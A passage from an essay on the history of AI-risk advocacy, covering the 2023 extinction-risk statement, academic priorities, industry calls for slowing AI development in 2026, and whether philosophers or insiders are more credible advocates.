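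By 2023, concern about AI risk no longer seemed to depend on these philosophers. If it had, the scandals should have weakened it. In May, six months after FTX collapsed, hundreds of AI scientists and company leaders signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, so the scandals clearly had not driven the scientists away. Chalmers and Dennett signed too, but DW's headline was about "top AI executives". The scandals may still have done harm, but it would be hard to see because ChatGPT came out in the same month that FTX collapsed and drew enormous attention to AI.

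Academia changed more slowly than the AI companies. In his 2023 preface to the volume by Beard and colleagues, Rees wrote that universities still gave extreme threats too low a priority, and that Cambridge was one of the few with a centre for studying them. He advised scientists to enlist "charismatic individuals" to amplify their voices, so he had not given up on the founders' original plan.

By 2026 the most prominent calls for caution came from inside the industry. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had both attended the 2015 conference in Puerto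 Rico.

People at AI companies who call for rules understand the technology, but listeners may suspect that their companies want the rules in order to hold back competitors. Bostrom, Chalmers and Price had no AI company to protect when they made their case, and an audience that distrusts the industry may find that more reassuring than technical expertise.
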